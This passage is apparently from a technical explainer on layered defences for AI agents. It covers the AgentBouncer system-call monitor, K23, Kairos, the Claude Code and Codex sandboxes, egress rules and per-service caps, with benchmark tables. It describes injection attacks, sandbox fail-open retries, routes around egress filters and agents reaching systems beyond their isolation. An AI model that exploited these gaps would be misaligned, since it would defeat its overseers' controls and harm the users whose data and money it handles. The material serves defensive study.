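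A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply the cap to both refunds if somebody writes a rule for the refund service's request format. Programs on the machine must accept the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read every password and customer record sent through it. It doesn't cover refund requests from other networks.

Only the refund service receives every refund, including those that staff issue by hand. It is also the only one of the four that would register a total of $80 if it applied the approved $40 to each of two kettles. But it has no information about the agent's task, so it cannot distinguish a refund prompted by a customer's complaint from one prompted by an injected instruction.

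### AgentBouncer's checks on system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that combines system calls with information about the task. In one test case, a malicious tool called validate_patch checks a patch, as advertised, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Checking the tool call alone is not enough here, because the call and its result both look normal, but the deletion requires a system call.

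AgentBouncer uses seccomp, a Linux feature that lets the kernel pause selected system calls and pass them to another process for a decision. It reduces each one to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then goes through four steps, stopping at the first that gives an answer:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run.
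2. It consults a preset profile. The default has 60 records that allow common requests, such as running system programs, and none that deny anything.
3. It checks whether an earlier decision allowed everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
4. It asks a language model, which receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request.

The model assesses whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It should deny anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request appears, the stronger the evidence of its safety must be. For example, adding a line to the user's shell startup file is reasonable if the task is to change the search path for programs, but suspicious if the task is to edit a README.

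A denial blocks one system call but leaves the program running. In the test case, the patch tool gets a permission error for the deletion, and the agent still finishes its task.

AgentBouncer adds a proxy for network traffic, because installing a package and sending out a stolen file can both appear as a connection to port 443. It allows connections only to the machine itself and to this proxy, which decrypts web requests and puts their method, address and content through the same four steps.

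Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with ordinary bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They delivered each goal in four ways: an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine and a poisoned repository. This gave 340 attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and AgentBouncer's judge. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns come from runs without an attack.

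| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 71.5 | Not applicable |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6 | 72.9 | 0.25 |
| AgentBouncer without the model | 0 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts to system events | 33.8 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8 | 63.5 | 25.9 |
| Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5 | 67.1 | 1.0 |
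| Llama Guard on the first prompt | 84.1 | 75.3 | Not applicable |
| Llama Guard on every tool call | 11.5 | 1.2 | 71.6 |

The third row is the most informative. The preset profile alone stopped every attack, but it also stopped nearly all the work, because AgentBouncer then denied anything the profile did not cover. Adding the model made the agent useful again but let 36 attacks through.

Most of those 36 were steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one category, 20 attacks tried to write malicious code into the shell startup file, and 5 succeeded because the model received the file's name but not the text. Two attacks succeeded because of remembered decisions. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to a whole system directory.

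Attacks succeeded more often when their instructions were in the user's task (14.1 percent) than when they came from a malicious tool or a poisoned repository (7.1 percent). The model receives the task as part of its input, so an instruction injected there can make a doubtful request look intended.

AgentSentinel examines events after they occur and kills the process responsible. In 24 attacks the full damage had happened by then, which shows the value of checking before the action. With only 85 tasks, the small differences in tasks solved between AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and no defence mean little.

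AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost of model calls by 38 percent, or $0.0036. It made about 28,000 decisions per task, and the model made fewer than eight of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the profile and the remembered decisions, each task would need more than 25 hours of model time and cost about $13.

The researchers also ran AgentBouncer with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge. In that setup, 7.6 percent of attacks succeeded, and the agent solved 87 percent of the tasks. They tested only one harness and adapted the attacks themselves from an existing collection.

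The attacks were ordinary malicious commands, so the results don't show whether AgentBouncer is open to the argument races that Watson exploited.

### K23 and missed system calls

A monitor at this level also has to receive every system call. Recent tools rewrite a program's machine code so that its system calls go to the monitor first. In *Clair Obscur*, however, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) found that existing tools could not reliably intercept all system calls and could corrupt a program's code and data.

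Their replacement, K23, works partly before the program runs and partly while it runs, and combines rewriting with several Linux interfaces. They report that it overcomes the main limitations and remains highly efficient. A security monitor must also be tamper-proof, and this coverage does not ensure that. AgentBouncer depends less on finding every instruction because it uses seccomp, which has the kernel pause the call.

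### Kairos and effects that can wait

AgentBouncer must allow or deny a system call when it arrives, although the evidence needed to decide may come later. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent following a setup guide from the web that tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever somebody commits code. Harmless guides do this too, so denying the installation would block legitimate work.

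Kairos runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can reach the user's project files, the network and the user only through three channels, all of which Kairos controls. It handles the hook like this:

1. The agent writes the hook. The text comes from an untrusted page, so Kairos saves it in a staging copy of the project. The agent works with this copy as if it were the real one.
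2. The agent commits some code, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside address.
3. The policy refuses to let the key out.
4. A separate language model, called the oracle, receives the record of these events and discards the hook. The real project never contained it.

For each effect, the policy first checks whether a rule forbids it. If none does, the policy releases the effect when the values that steer it, such as an address or a command, come from trusted sources and its data is allowed to go to its destination. It defers everything else to the oracle, which can be a person instead of a model. The oracle cannot release anything that a rule has refused.

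Because Kairos can hold an effect and release it later, it can enforce more kinds of policy than the monitors in Schneider's proof.

A request to an outside service has no staging copy. If the request changes something, Kairos can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a page, the oracle decides before the request leaves. For the shop's script, Kairos could hold the refund while the agent drafts an email to the customer. The oracle would have to decide on the refund before the agent could send that email, since the email might depend on a payment that never happened. If the oracle refuses the refund, Kairos has to notify the agent, because the stand-in reply is still in the model's context. Kairos cannot take back a refund after releasing it.

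The researchers tested Kairos on three benchmarks. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases. In AutoDojo, another model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Each cell gives the percentage without Kairos and then with it.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 → 2.7 | 82.7 → 85.1 | 59.8 → 69.5 |
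| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3 → 1.3 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 72.0 → 76.5 |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3 → 2.4 | 29.8 → 32.3 | 24.6 → 34.0 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 55.5 → 37.1 |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 8.8 | 66.7 → 65.3 | Not reported |

In the same AgentDojo tests with GPT-4.1, CaMeL let through 0.2 percent of attacks but completed 38 percent of ordinary tasks, while Progent let through 11.5 percent and completed 78.2 percent.

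Much of Kairos's usefulness depends on the oracle. When Kairos refused every deferred effect, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1 to 42.7 percent. The large loss under attack on AgentDyn occurred instead because later steps often needed the result of an effect that Kairos was holding. Tasks that had to continue past two or more held effects kept only 62 percent of their success rate.

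None of these tests used the microVM, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. An adapter passed each tool call to Kairos, and the policy specified which argument held the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and web requests, so its policy could express fewer rules and would probably defer more. The table is evidence for the policy and the oracle, but the claim that nothing bypasses Kairos rests on the design.

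The boundary alone added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request. The oracle used 17.7 percent more tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent more under attack.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

The sandboxes that ship with coding agents use simpler rules about files and hosts. Anthropic points out that file rules and network rules depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to get around the network rules.

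The defaults differ considerably. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network | No host until someone allows it | Off |
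| Check on network traffic | A proxy compares host names with a list | None once the network is on, unless the user also turns on a proxy |

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Sandboxed commands cannot write to Claude Code's settings files. This closes one of the routes that Li and colleagues found, but only for shell commands.

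Two of the defaults fail open. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode the user gets a prompt before the retry, but in bypass mode it runs without one. A standing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a user who added such a rule may have allowed the command to run outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

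Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program for unattended work. Any of these can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools and local MCP servers. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly than a container, which shares the host's kernel.

### Egress rules and the services they leave open

An egress rule, which restricts the traffic that leaves the agent's environment, can remove the network routes around the gateway. For the shop, it would work like this:

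1. The harness and all its tools run inside a virtual machine.
2. A firewall outside that machine drops every connection except those to the gateway and the model provider.
3. The refund and email services accept connections only from the gateway.

The script in the earlier example could no longer contact the refund service. It could still request a refund through the gateway, which would apply the $50 cap. The agent could therefore keep its shell. The shop's rules on refunds and email would hold for everything that leaves the machine by that route, but files inside the machine would remain unprotected.

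Coding agents need more destinations, such as package registries. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Several shared services remain as routes under most such rules:

- **The model provider.** The harness has to send it everything the model reads. Kairos logs this traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider does not work with the attacker. Tools that run on the provider's servers are also beyond the firewall.
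- **Name lookup.** A program has to turn a host name into an address before it connects. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI warns that the answer can change between the check and the connection, and recommends another control at a lower level. Claude Code's proxy does the lookup itself.
- **Local sockets.** Programs on the same machine can exchange messages without using the network. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to the socket of Docker, which manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole host.
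- **Large websites.** A rule that allows github.com allows every account on it. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also relies on the host name that the program supplies, and the encrypted request may be meant for a different host.
- **Shared files.** Code that the agent writes may run later on a developer's machine or an automated build server. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that AgentBouncer may not recognize an attack whose effect comes after the agent's run.

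In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems even though their developers had meant to isolate them. *Kairos* cites recent incidents as evidence that agents can compromise infrastructure far outside their task.

### The refund service's own check

The refund service can enforce the $50 limit per ticket on every route at once and lock the ticket while it does so.

If the agent and staff share an account, the service can't tell them apart, and a limit that suits the agent will also block a manager. The agent should therefore have its own credential, preferably one that permits very little. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent a credential with narrower access to the repository. The shop could similarly issue a credential that permits only the one refund granted on ticket 4417. A script that found this credential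 could do no more than the agent was already allowed to do.

However, a check inside a service protects only that service. The shop can change its refund service but probably not its email provider, which may offer no way to restrict a credential to one recipient. The gateway would then have to restrict the recipient, and an egress rule would have to keep other programs from contacting the provider.

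### How the layers fail together

With all of these checks in place, a single failure often leaves another limit on refunds.

| Failure | What still limits refunds |
|---|---|
| A script finds a refund credential | The egress rule and the service's cap |
| Someone types $500 instead of $50 in the gateway's policy | The service's cap, if someone set it separately |
| A program escapes from the virtual machine | The service's cap, unless the program also obtains a manager's credential |
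| An injected instruction requests $40 on a ticket that has had no refund | Nothing stops this refund, but the service's cap limits the total on the ticket |

How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. AgentBouncer missed 10.6 percent of attacks. If a second layer independently missed 10 percent, about 1.1 percent would get past both. But if AgentBouncer also missed all of the attacks that the second layer missed, the full 10 percent would get past both. A second model with the same information might well miss the same attacks, because most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer did not look clearly harmful. A fixed cap in the refund service would fail for different reasons, so it adds more protection than another model would.

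The layers can also depend on the same things. If the gateway, the proxy and the system-call monitor run on one machine, a flaw in its kernel could disable all three. One administrator may be able to change every policy, and a manager's stolen login may pass every check. The $50 figure may come from a single document. If the manager meant $50 per customer but wrote $50 per ticket, the gateway and the refund service will both let a customer with three tickets collect $150.
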